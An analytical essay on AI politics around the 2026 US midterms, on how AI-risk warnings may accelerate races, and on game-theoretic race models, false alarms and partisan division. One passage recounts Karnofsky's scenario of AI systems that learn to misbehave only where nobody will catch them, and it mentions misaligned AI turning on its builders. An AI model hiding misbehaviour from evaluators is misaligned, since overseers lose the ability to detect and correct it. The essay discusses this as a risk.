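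To measure the money's influence, an analyst would have to estimate how each candidate would have done without it, for example from the seat's past results and the national swing, and check whether the funded candidates beat that estimate. The 2026 elections offer little data for this. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single race.

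That race was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost. But *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the nomination still went to a candidate with a similar policy. The spending may still have discouraged other lawmakers who were thinking of writing a bill like the RAISE Act. These committees exist largely to have that effect, which win rates don't measure.

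The defeat also cost the winners future donations. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected, and in October the network's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again.

Both super PAC networks largely avoided the subject of AI in their advertisements, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Voters who saw the ads may not have known that AI was involved, so we can learn almost nothing about public opinion on AI from a win for one of the networks' candidates. The money also didn't reliably buy loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out for state AI rules that its donors opposed.

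### A Democratic wave, data centres or superintelligence

Democrats would probably have done very well in 2026 even if nobody had mentioned AI. Trump's approval stood at 38%, and nearly two-thirds of voters blamed him for high prices. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network, Public First or Leading the Future, lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than the others. Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". This result is also hard to interpret, because Democrats won in many unlikely places that night.

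The ballot measures had no party label, and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in how people voted on them, which a swing to the Democrats can't explain. Despite that swing, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, lost his seat after Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent over $1 million against him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. One race with its own local disputes is weak evidence, but it would be worth studying closely.

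Anger about data centres crossed party lines, but it probably had little to do with superintelligence. People talked about electricity, water and the environment. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they were for surveillance. In Michigan, young union members told Mamo they were afraid for the careers they were just starting. He thought voters were angry less about any particular use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control.

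Warnings from the industry may have fed this mood. Persily thought that executives' public warnings about jobs and other risks had made people more anxious, and that this affected how they saw nearby data centers. Some of the warnings reached the campaign in altered form. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that the "titans of Silicon Valley" dig bunkers for themselves while warning that AI risks human extinction. He used the extinction warning to portray billionaires as selfish, which might please campaigners who want attention whatever the message, but worry those who care more about its quality.

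Abdul El-Sayed is the best example of a candidate who campaigned on superintelligence itself. He called AI the most important issue of the election, proposed a ban on superintelligence and won a Senate seat in Michigan. But he tied the subject to jobs and affordability, and he was a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats, so we can conclude only that proposing the ban didn't prevent his win.

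People who fear superintelligence may not care why voters oppose data centres, as long as less gets built. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, promised to keep a moratorium on new data centres in place until the state passes rules on water, power and property rights. Curi reports that Texas accounts for 41% of the new American capacity expected in 2028 and that nearly two-thirds of the national total could face delays, though most analysts don't expect a permanent halt.

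The weakness of this alliance is that its members would stop pressing for regulation at different points. If Texas made the companies pay for their own power and water, many opponents would have what they wanted, and on Wlezien's model they would stop asking for more. The companies could then train any AI system they liked in the new buildings, because rules about power and water don't require them to test their systems.

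### Congress after the election

The new majorities don't take their seats until January 2027, so in the weeks after the election lawmakers took positions more than they passed laws. The clearest vote was on the subject voters had raised. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with electricity. The bill would also change the federal permitting process, so some of the 73 senators may have supported it because they wanted faster construction.

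Lawmakers from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and to brief Congress quickly after incidents. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a scandal about Nvidia's dealings with China. Those limits could become the first significant AI law after the election, though they would have little to do with what voters said in exit polls.

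Sanders asked the new majority for a national moratorium on data centres, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said action couldn't wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

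The FRONTIER Act is the bill most likely to become an AI safety law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It would require independent audits and incident reports from developers of the largest models, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The original version would stop states from adding their own requirements in the areas it covers, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that she is also adding disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't yet agreed to the changes.

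Trahan may go ahead without him, and a Democratic House could pass her version. But even if every Democratic senator voted for it, the bill would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump then vetoed it and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House to override him. Most of those Republicans will have constituents who dislike AI but voted for them anyway.

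## How warnings can speed up the race

A senator who hears that AI is dangerous may vote to regulate it, or she may decide that her country should build it before China does. Two months before the pause letter, Karnofsky (2023) described in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* how someone trying to raise the alarm could accidentally cause the second reaction.

### A friend who hears half the argument

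In Karnofsky's story, you want to convince a friend that AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes and that building it in a hurry could be dangerous. He won't care about the danger unless he believes AI could become that powerful, so you start with that point. Unfortunately, it is also the easier one to understand. Your friend gets excited, decides that the people and countries he likes must have this technology first, and sets out to help them build it.

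The friend has adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, in which the main question is whether the right or the wrong people will build powerful AI. In the caution frame, it is whether everyone will lose because somebody made a mistake. The two frames often recommend opposite actions. Someone worried about competition may want more money for a favoured laboratory and a tougher foreign policy, while someone worried about mistakes may want less investment, outside monitoring and more trust between the great powers. Karnofsky sees some sense in both frames but expects people to overrate competition. He worries most about national security officials, who spend their careers trying to keep ahead of other countries and may pay less attention to a danger that threatens every country.

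He wrote that he had seen this happen in "multiple significant instances" but that he shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check the claim. Participants in the 2023 forum exchange had the same fear, also with little data. The message tests described earlier don't settle the question, because their published results cover concern and support for regulation, not whether readers afterwards wanted their own country to go faster.

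Karnofsky would rather people didn't spread either of two messages on its own. One is that powerful AI is important and may arrive soon, and the other is that AI could be dangerous, when the speaker makes little effort to explain how. Listeners who are told that AI is dangerous will also take it to be powerful. They may also relax too early if they have the wrong danger in mind. Karnofsky imagines a period of alarming incidents, after which developers train their systems to behave better and the incidents become rarer. The public concludes that the problem is solved, when the systems have actually learned to misbehave only where nobody will catch them.

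He most wants people to hear that a misaligned AI could turn on the people who built it, because that danger gives no side a reason to hurry. He also wants them to know that safety tests can mislead, and that companies should have to show a system is safe before they release it. He thinks listeners should be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, which they can't learn to do from a headline.

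The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning seems to fail this test, since it names extinction without explaining how AI might cause it. It also compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which could lead readers either away from a race or toward one, since several countries have raced to build nuclear weapons but none has treated a pandemic as a contest to win.

### Drawing attention to what people already know

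In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. The harmful information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Bostrom also described an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an already public idea adds to the risk.

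His explanation is that an attacker has many ways to do harm and must search for the best one. If defenders keep discussing viruses, the attacker may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. The comparison with AI is imperfect because most AI developers aren't trying to hurt anyone. Still, investors and ministers also have to search among many technologies for ones to fund, and a warning that one of them could decide the fate of civilisation makes it stand out.

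Bostrom points out that discussing an idea that is already public can still draw more attention to it. This weakens the argument that warnings reveal little now that everyone has seen ChatGPT, though by 2026 that argument was mostly right about general warnings.

A general could read a detailed warning, such as Amodei's forecast about AI agents taking over the internet, as a reason to restrain such agents or as a description of a weapon that his enemies might soon have. This complicates Karnofsky's advice, because the detail that makes a warning easier to understand can also make it more useful to someone who wants to race.

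Silence also has risks. Bostrom pointed out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can convince an adversary that it is valuable. He suspected that research into existential risks does more good than harm, although he admitted that this was partly what "one likes to believe".

### People who heard the whole argument

The leading AI companies are the best-documented cases of alarm speeding up development. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer the following year that AI was his number one risk for this century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised the same book on his blog in early 2015, and that December he and Musk helped found OpenAI.

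Altman explained the reasoning behind OpenAI in a May 2015 email to Musk, which later came out in their legal dispute. He thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace later left to found Anthropic, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. People worried about AI founded all three companies, and DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, which in turn helped prompt the founding of Anthropic.

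Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence for two decades when Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that he had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as capable people. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and mattered to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic, but the claim about DeepMind has independent support, since its founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute.

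Without the warnings, Hassabis and Legg would probably still have tried to start DeepMind, though they might have needed longer to find the money. Hassabis had wanted to build thinking machines since his youth, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. We also notice the alarmed readers who founded companies more than the ones who didn't. Many readers of Bostrom's book went into alignment research, campaigned for a slowdown, or did nothing.

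Others might well have built similar systems, though not necessarily as soon. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Before ChatGPT, Google also had a capable conversational model that it was reluctant to release widely. ChatGPT's success made Google hurry its own chatbot to market. If alarmed founders brought powerful AI forward by even two years, alignment researchers have two years less to do their work.

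The founders' concern also led them to fund safety research that other companies might have neglected. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as a way to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The same research therefore contributed to both safety and the race, and nobody can say with much confidence which contribution is larger.

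These founders don't fit Karnofsky's story very well. Unlike the friend who left before the second half of the argument, they knew that AI might harm the people who built it, and they concluded that careful people should build it before careless ones did. Karnofsky himself has been close to this decision, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

The warnings that reached the founders were also long books and essays for small audiences, not four-minute interviews, so this history is weak evidence against crude publicity in particular. It is stronger evidence against the quality-first hope that people who understand the danger will stay out of the race. Even when a better explanation corrects a reader's mistake about the danger, it can't by itself persuade him to trust his rivals.

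### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh described how a race to AGI might emerge. Companies and countries were already competing in many areas of AI, with different leaders in each. Once AGI seemed imminent, people might come to believe there could be only one winner, and act accordingly.

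A campaigner who warns that superintelligence may be a few years away, and that whoever controls it will control the future, is trying to frighten people into caution. But a government that believes both claims and doubts that China will be cautious has a reason to hurry. In a passage excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a June 2023 *Nature* editorial similarly argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to control it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

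Something like this happened in the Biden administration. According to Transformer, senior officials became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release and accepted that it might arrive soon and suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. They focused on stopping China from getting there first, mainly by restricting its access to advanced chips. Jason Matheny, whose work *WIRED* linked to those restrictions, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. This is the closest match to Karnofsky's worry about national security officials, although the effect on speed is unclear. The chip controls presumably slowed Chinese developers, but they may also have made an agreement with China harder to reach.

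Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The timing suggests the essay may have influenced the recommendation, but doesn't show that it did.

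Plenty of race rhetoric had nothing to do with AI risk. American fears of losing to China rose sharply in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a secret AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions from the government, a claim one official later judged to be a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of SB 1047 warned Californians that the bill would help China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

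This kind of race doesn't require belief in AGI, either. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to President Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, while the administration sought "global dominance" by selling American chips and software as widely as possible. In September 2026, the month of Amodei's appeal for restraint, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But he had talked about AI in those terms since long before Amodei's essay, so the declaration is weak evidence that the warning backfired.

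Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also paid for some of the think-tank work the article criticises. Transformer therefore has no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of alarm about AGI.

The harm would be greatest if the race were partly imaginary. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in China's main plan for AI, which focuses on using the technology across the economy. Rendall and colleagues also think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Some Chinese executives are more ambitious. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. American rhetoric could strengthen these executives' position. The AI plan that the US published in 2025 opens with a sentence about a race for dominance, and a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the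 plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. British experts argued in a 2026 essay collection that the danger of the race framing lies less in whether it is accurate than in its power to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

Racing can be a mistake even for someone who cares only about winning. Bostrom considers a country far ahead of its rival in military technology. If its discoveries leak faster as the gap widens, extra research won't extend its lead for long, and both countries will reach more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country does best by advancing as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could provoke a war, because a state that fears falling permanently behind may be quicker to attack in a crisis.

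### A model of the race

A warning can therefore both teach people that AI is dangerous and make them more afraid of a rival getting it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race that helps to show how these effects might combine.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

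Suppose two teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and μ = 1. Both choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Either team's AI would succeed with probability s, and a team's own success is worth e more to it than its rival's, so winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The gain is therefore s × e × ε. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to succeed, which loses it ε/2. Neither team wants to change when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = 1/(2e), or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula, s = μ/(en) for n teams, gives the same result.

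They assumed that teams know how dangerous their own shortcuts are. To represent a public or a government that underestimates the danger, we can add a factor k, which isn't in their paper, for the share of the danger that the teams perceive. A team then believes its AI will succeed with probability 1 − k(1 − s). Balancing gain and cost as before gives e × [1 − k(1 − s)] = k/2, which rearranges to

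s = 1 − 1/k + 1/(2e),

again kept between 0 and 1. At k = 1 this becomes Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

Suppose that before any warning, the teams perceive 80% of the danger and regard a rival's success as half as good as their own. The table shows how the risk changes if a warning corrects their view of the danger, raises enmity to its maximum, or does both.

| Effect of the warning | k | e | Safety s | Risk of disaster |
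|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Corrects the view of the danger | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Raises enmity | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Does both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. In the last row, the warning doubles the risk even though it leaves both teams fully informed about the danger. The teams resemble the founders of the AI companies, who understood the danger and raced because they didn't trust anyone else to win.

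A warning that fully corrects perceptions can still lower the risk if it raises enmity (e) a little. If the risk starts at 25% and e at 0.5, a warning that raises e to two-thirds leaves the risk at 25%, and one that raises e further raises the risk. The effect also depends on the starting level of enmity. If e is already 0.8, the risk before the warning is 62.5%, so a warning that corrects perceptions and raises e to 1 lowers the risk to 50%. This may be closer to the situation in late 2026. If officials in Washington already think of a Chinese victory as a near-disaster, there is less trust for another warning to destroy than there was in 2015.

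When campaigners test their messages, they could ask readers how worried they are and also how bad it would be if China built superintelligence safely before the United States did. A message that raises the first answer a little and the second a lot would look successful in most existing tests.

Adding a team can also raise the risk. With k = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams run no risk, but a third brings the risk to 33%, because each team now has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners. An alarmed founder who starts a new laboratory adds a team. He would reply that his laboratory is more careful than the others, but the model can't represent that difference because every team in it reasons the same way.

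Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, about 56% when each knows only its own, and about 42% when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take chances. In this model, news about which team is ahead could do more harm than news about AI's dangers.

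A newer model suggests the opposite. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other is holding back. High risk also rules out racing forever. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators makes more sense in this model than in the older one.

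### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams, unlike those in their model, are uncertain about capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their plans as the race goes on. The model also has no government that can make everyone slow down. Politicians who take a warning seriously can pass a law or sign a treaty, which would make the teams' own choices matter much less. The Bletchley declaration didn't restrain anyone, but the United States and China both signed it, so alarm can bring rivals into talks.

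In an article for Time in May 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed further gaps in simple race models. She argued that a decision to race should depend on how much safer a slower pace would be, how far one side's precautions protect everyone else, and whether coming second would be a small loss or a calamity. Her main objection is that the AI itself could be the winner, whereas in a classic arms race one side can hope to get ahead and win.

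The model also makes enmity look more independent of the danger than it is. It counts a team's own success as 1 and a disaster as 0, so e measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. Suppose a government values its own success at 10, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −90. Its own success is then worth 10 more than a rival's and 100 more than a disaster, so e is 0.1. At that level, both teams take full precautions even if they perceive only 80% of the danger. A warning that convinces people a disaster would be far worse than losing to a rival therefore lowers e, and could slow the race even if it doesn't mention how likely a disaster is. This is an argument for talking about extinction, even though messages about it did poorly in the tests.

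*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each either pause or race to superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state races when it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the advantage of winning. When both think the harm would be great enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think the harm would be somewhere in between, both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to be the only one that stops. In that situation, a warning about the danger isn't enough, and the states also need a way to check on each other. In another case, the leading state pauses but the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

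Roussel and colleagues found that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. A campaigner who says superintelligence will certainly arrive in two years and let its owner rule the world therefore gives both states stronger reasons to race. An honest "it might be possible, and nobody knows how to control it" would make a worse headline but do less harm.

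The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of moratorium the paper analyses. The paper argues that states are moving towards a pause because people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as harmful, and it cites open letters and opinion polls as evidence. But in its model, governments make the decisions. A president who dismisses the danger, as Trump has, will see little reason to pause, however worried voters are.

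## When warnings come early, fail or divide people

Publicity about AI risk can also do harm years later. A campaigner who warns carelessly may frighten some people today but make audiences in 2030 sceptical of a more careful speaker.

### The price of a false alarm

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A careful source warns about 80% of the systems that are dangerous and 10% of those that aren't. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless, so the source would give 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at 80/170, or about 47%.

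A careless source is like the self-interested company described earlier, whose warning raised belief only from 10% to 14%. With the same 1,000 systems, a careless source would give 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones. It would miss fewer real dangers (10 instead of 20), which matters if missing one could be fatal, but people would have to act on all 630 warnings to get that benefit.

Listeners often can't tell careful sources from careless ones. If they think the two kinds are equally common, any warning should raise their belief to 21%, so a careful source moves them by 11 percentage points instead of 37. Much of the harm from careless warnings falls on other people, so careless campaigners have little reason to stop.

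A false alarm does the most damage to a trusted source. Someone who was 90% sure that a source was careful should be only 60% sure after a false alarm, because careless sources give false alarms six times as often. The source's next warning would then raise that person's belief in a danger to 24%, instead of 38%. For someone who was only 50% sure that the source was careful, the warning would raise belief to 16%, instead of 21%. Scientists therefore probably have more to lose from a false alarm than technology executives, whom the public already distrusts.

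### GPT-2 and the worry of 2023

The best-known supposed false alarm in AI concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. News outlets described the model in headlines as too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

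Sceptics still cite GPT-2 when an AI company says that a model is dangerous. But OpenAI had claimed less than the headlines did. It called the staged release an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The public didn't hear those caveats, and the headlines' stronger claims later looked foolish.

The lasting damage seems limited. In autumn 2026 OpenAI held back a model on safety grounds, as it had in 2019, and Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, treated this as a sign that the biggest companies might have a real problem. But he is one journalist, and by then he could point to the Hugging Face break-in, while OpenAI had only a forecast to support its 2019 warning.

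In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, some people who had long worried about AI risk feared that their outreach had succeeded too soon. They worried that audiences now thought catastrophe was a few years away, when it might be decades away. If nothing terrible had happened by 2028, politicians who had staked their reputations on the danger would look silly, and people would remember the episode as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on how growth might end in collapse. Those politicians would be hardest to persuade again just as the risk became acute.

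They suggested an easy remedy: campaigners should say that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and that preparation has to start early because it takes a long time. They also advised campaigners to stay on good terms with researchers who study present harms, since those researchers would probably look right until dangerous AI arrived.

Others doubted that anyone would feel misled, because AI would keep improving in full view and nobody in 2033 would dismiss the warnings of 2023 as unfounded. The reply was that people who use AI every day without coming to harm may well conclude that the worriers tried to delay something wonderful.

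A similar worry is that a weak first argument inoculates people against better ones. Someone who first hears about AI risk from a crank may come to see it as something cranks believe, and that impression is hard to change. Experiments by the psychologist William McGuire in the early 1960s gave this idea some support. People resisted attacks on a belief better if they had already read weaker attacks along with rebuttals of them. This suggests that a crude warning does most harm when a competent sceptic answers it straight away, as tends to happen in a televised debate, and that it may do no such harm if nobody answers it.

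### What has happened since

The embarrassment that people feared in 2023 hasn't happened. Governments did lose interest by early 2025, but mainly because they wanted growth and feared falling behind China. Few said the warnings had proved false.

After three years of warnings, many voters still took the idea of extinction seriously, but few saw AI as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

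The warnings of September 2026 were news to much of the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the online panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Ball found it strange that Coxon's posts made such an impact when they contained nothing new. One explanation, which fits the low figures for unprompted awareness, is that most people had missed the earlier warnings and so hadn't grown tired of them.

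A Politico poll that month also found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

None of this refutes the caution of 2023, which was about a world where AI stays fairly harmless for a decade or more. The break-ins of summer 2026 make that world less likely, but the decade doesn't end until 2033. People who attached dates to their warnings are now most at risk of losing credibility. Coxon wrote that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If there has been no catastrophe by the start of 2031, sceptics will quote him for years, mostly without the word "could".

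### Will AI go the way of climate change?

In 1998, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun. Ten years later the figures were 76% and 41%. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 to study how this gap grew. By 2010 Americans were further apart on the environment than on any other issue she compared, including health care and illegal immigration.

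Guber then sorted people by how well they said they understood global warming. She found that party mattered only as people learned about the subject and picked up what their party's politicians thought of it. This counts against the hope that information will produce agreement. Guber was tempted to conclude that Al Gore and other activists had emboldened their opponents and helped make the subject partisan.

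Guber's data can't show that Gore caused the split. She had three surveys, each of different people, and Republican politicians and oil companies were also active on the issue in those years. People who follow politics closely would know more about climate change and take more cues from their party even if no activist had made a film. Guber also describes an earlier study of opinion around the Kyoto Protocol, which found that cue-taking was strongest among people who knew little about warming.

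The LessWrong post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* used Guber's work to warn that AI could divide the public as climate change did. It claims that half the public became substantially more sceptical about climate change as the evidence grew. The Gallup figures above show a smaller shift, with Republicans falling by six points while Democrats rose by 30. A campaigner who looked only at the national average would have called that decade a success, but the split was a problem in Congress, where a climate law needed votes from both parties.

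So far Americans are much less divided about AI. Public First, a London research firm unconnected with the American super PAC of that name, conducted the Politico poll of 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei's essay. The table combines figures from The Express Tribune and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) and groups people by their 2024 vote.

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
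|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | about two-thirds | 70% | 60% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Pause development to reduce the risks | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know | 22% | 13% | 16% |

The most frightened group is the same size among Harris voters as among Trump voters. Voters differ more on the remedy. Harris voters favor a pause by two to one, while Trump voters are almost evenly split.

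Nobody has yet shown that the gap between Democrats and Republicans is growing. In a Fox News poll in April, 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably and 53% of Republicans viewed it favourably, so the gap in favourable views was at least 14 points (Fox News, *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll published in October, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). These polls and the September poll that found a ten-point gap on extinction asked different questions, so together they don't establish a trend.

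The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has a better survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center asked about 1,300 people the same core questions in February–March and again in June–July, and broke the answers down by party. Both waves came before September, so they make a useful baseline. But each wave included perhaps 450 people from each party, so the party gap would have to change by about nine points before anyone could rule out chance.

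The gap may widen, because Trump and Sanders now give voters opposite cues, of the kind that Guber thought mattered. On her account, Republicans who follow AI news closely should become less worried first, which pollsters could check now. But Trump's cue doesn't seem very powerful yet, since 60% of his voters disagree with him about the risk. The Los Angeles Times also reports that most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, and that few Americans think either party has an advantage on the issue. That agreement may not last, since the parties also agreed about the climate in 1998 and later divided over it.

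### Alexander against Pinker

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, quarrelled publicly with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Both write well for large audiences, so their exchange shows roughly how good the public debate gets.

The bad feeling went back to at least March 2023, when Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted Pinker as saying that discussions of the AI threat were "unmoored" from cognitive psychology, the history of technology and "real AI". He accused participants of piling one dubious assumption on another. In September 2026 Alexander, irritated by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake.

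Pinker declined to debate in an open letter, saying that such debates are contests for spectators. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, but thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He also pointed out that many of the people driving the race came from the community that warned about it.

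Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". His main charge was that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much smarter, and had been proved wrong each time by newer models. By the logic of the false-alarm example, a sceptic who always says that progress is about to stop gives listeners as little information as a campaigner who always warns.

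They also had a substantive disagreement about how capable AI could become. Pinker argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising until a machine is all-powerful. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that his argument didn't depend on that view of intelligence. He said that GPT-6 is plainly smarter than GPT-3, that the models that translate best also tend to write and forecast best, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. His reply answers the claim that "smarter" is meaningless, but it does less to answer Pinker's point about the need for experiments, which limits how fast even a very clever machine could learn.

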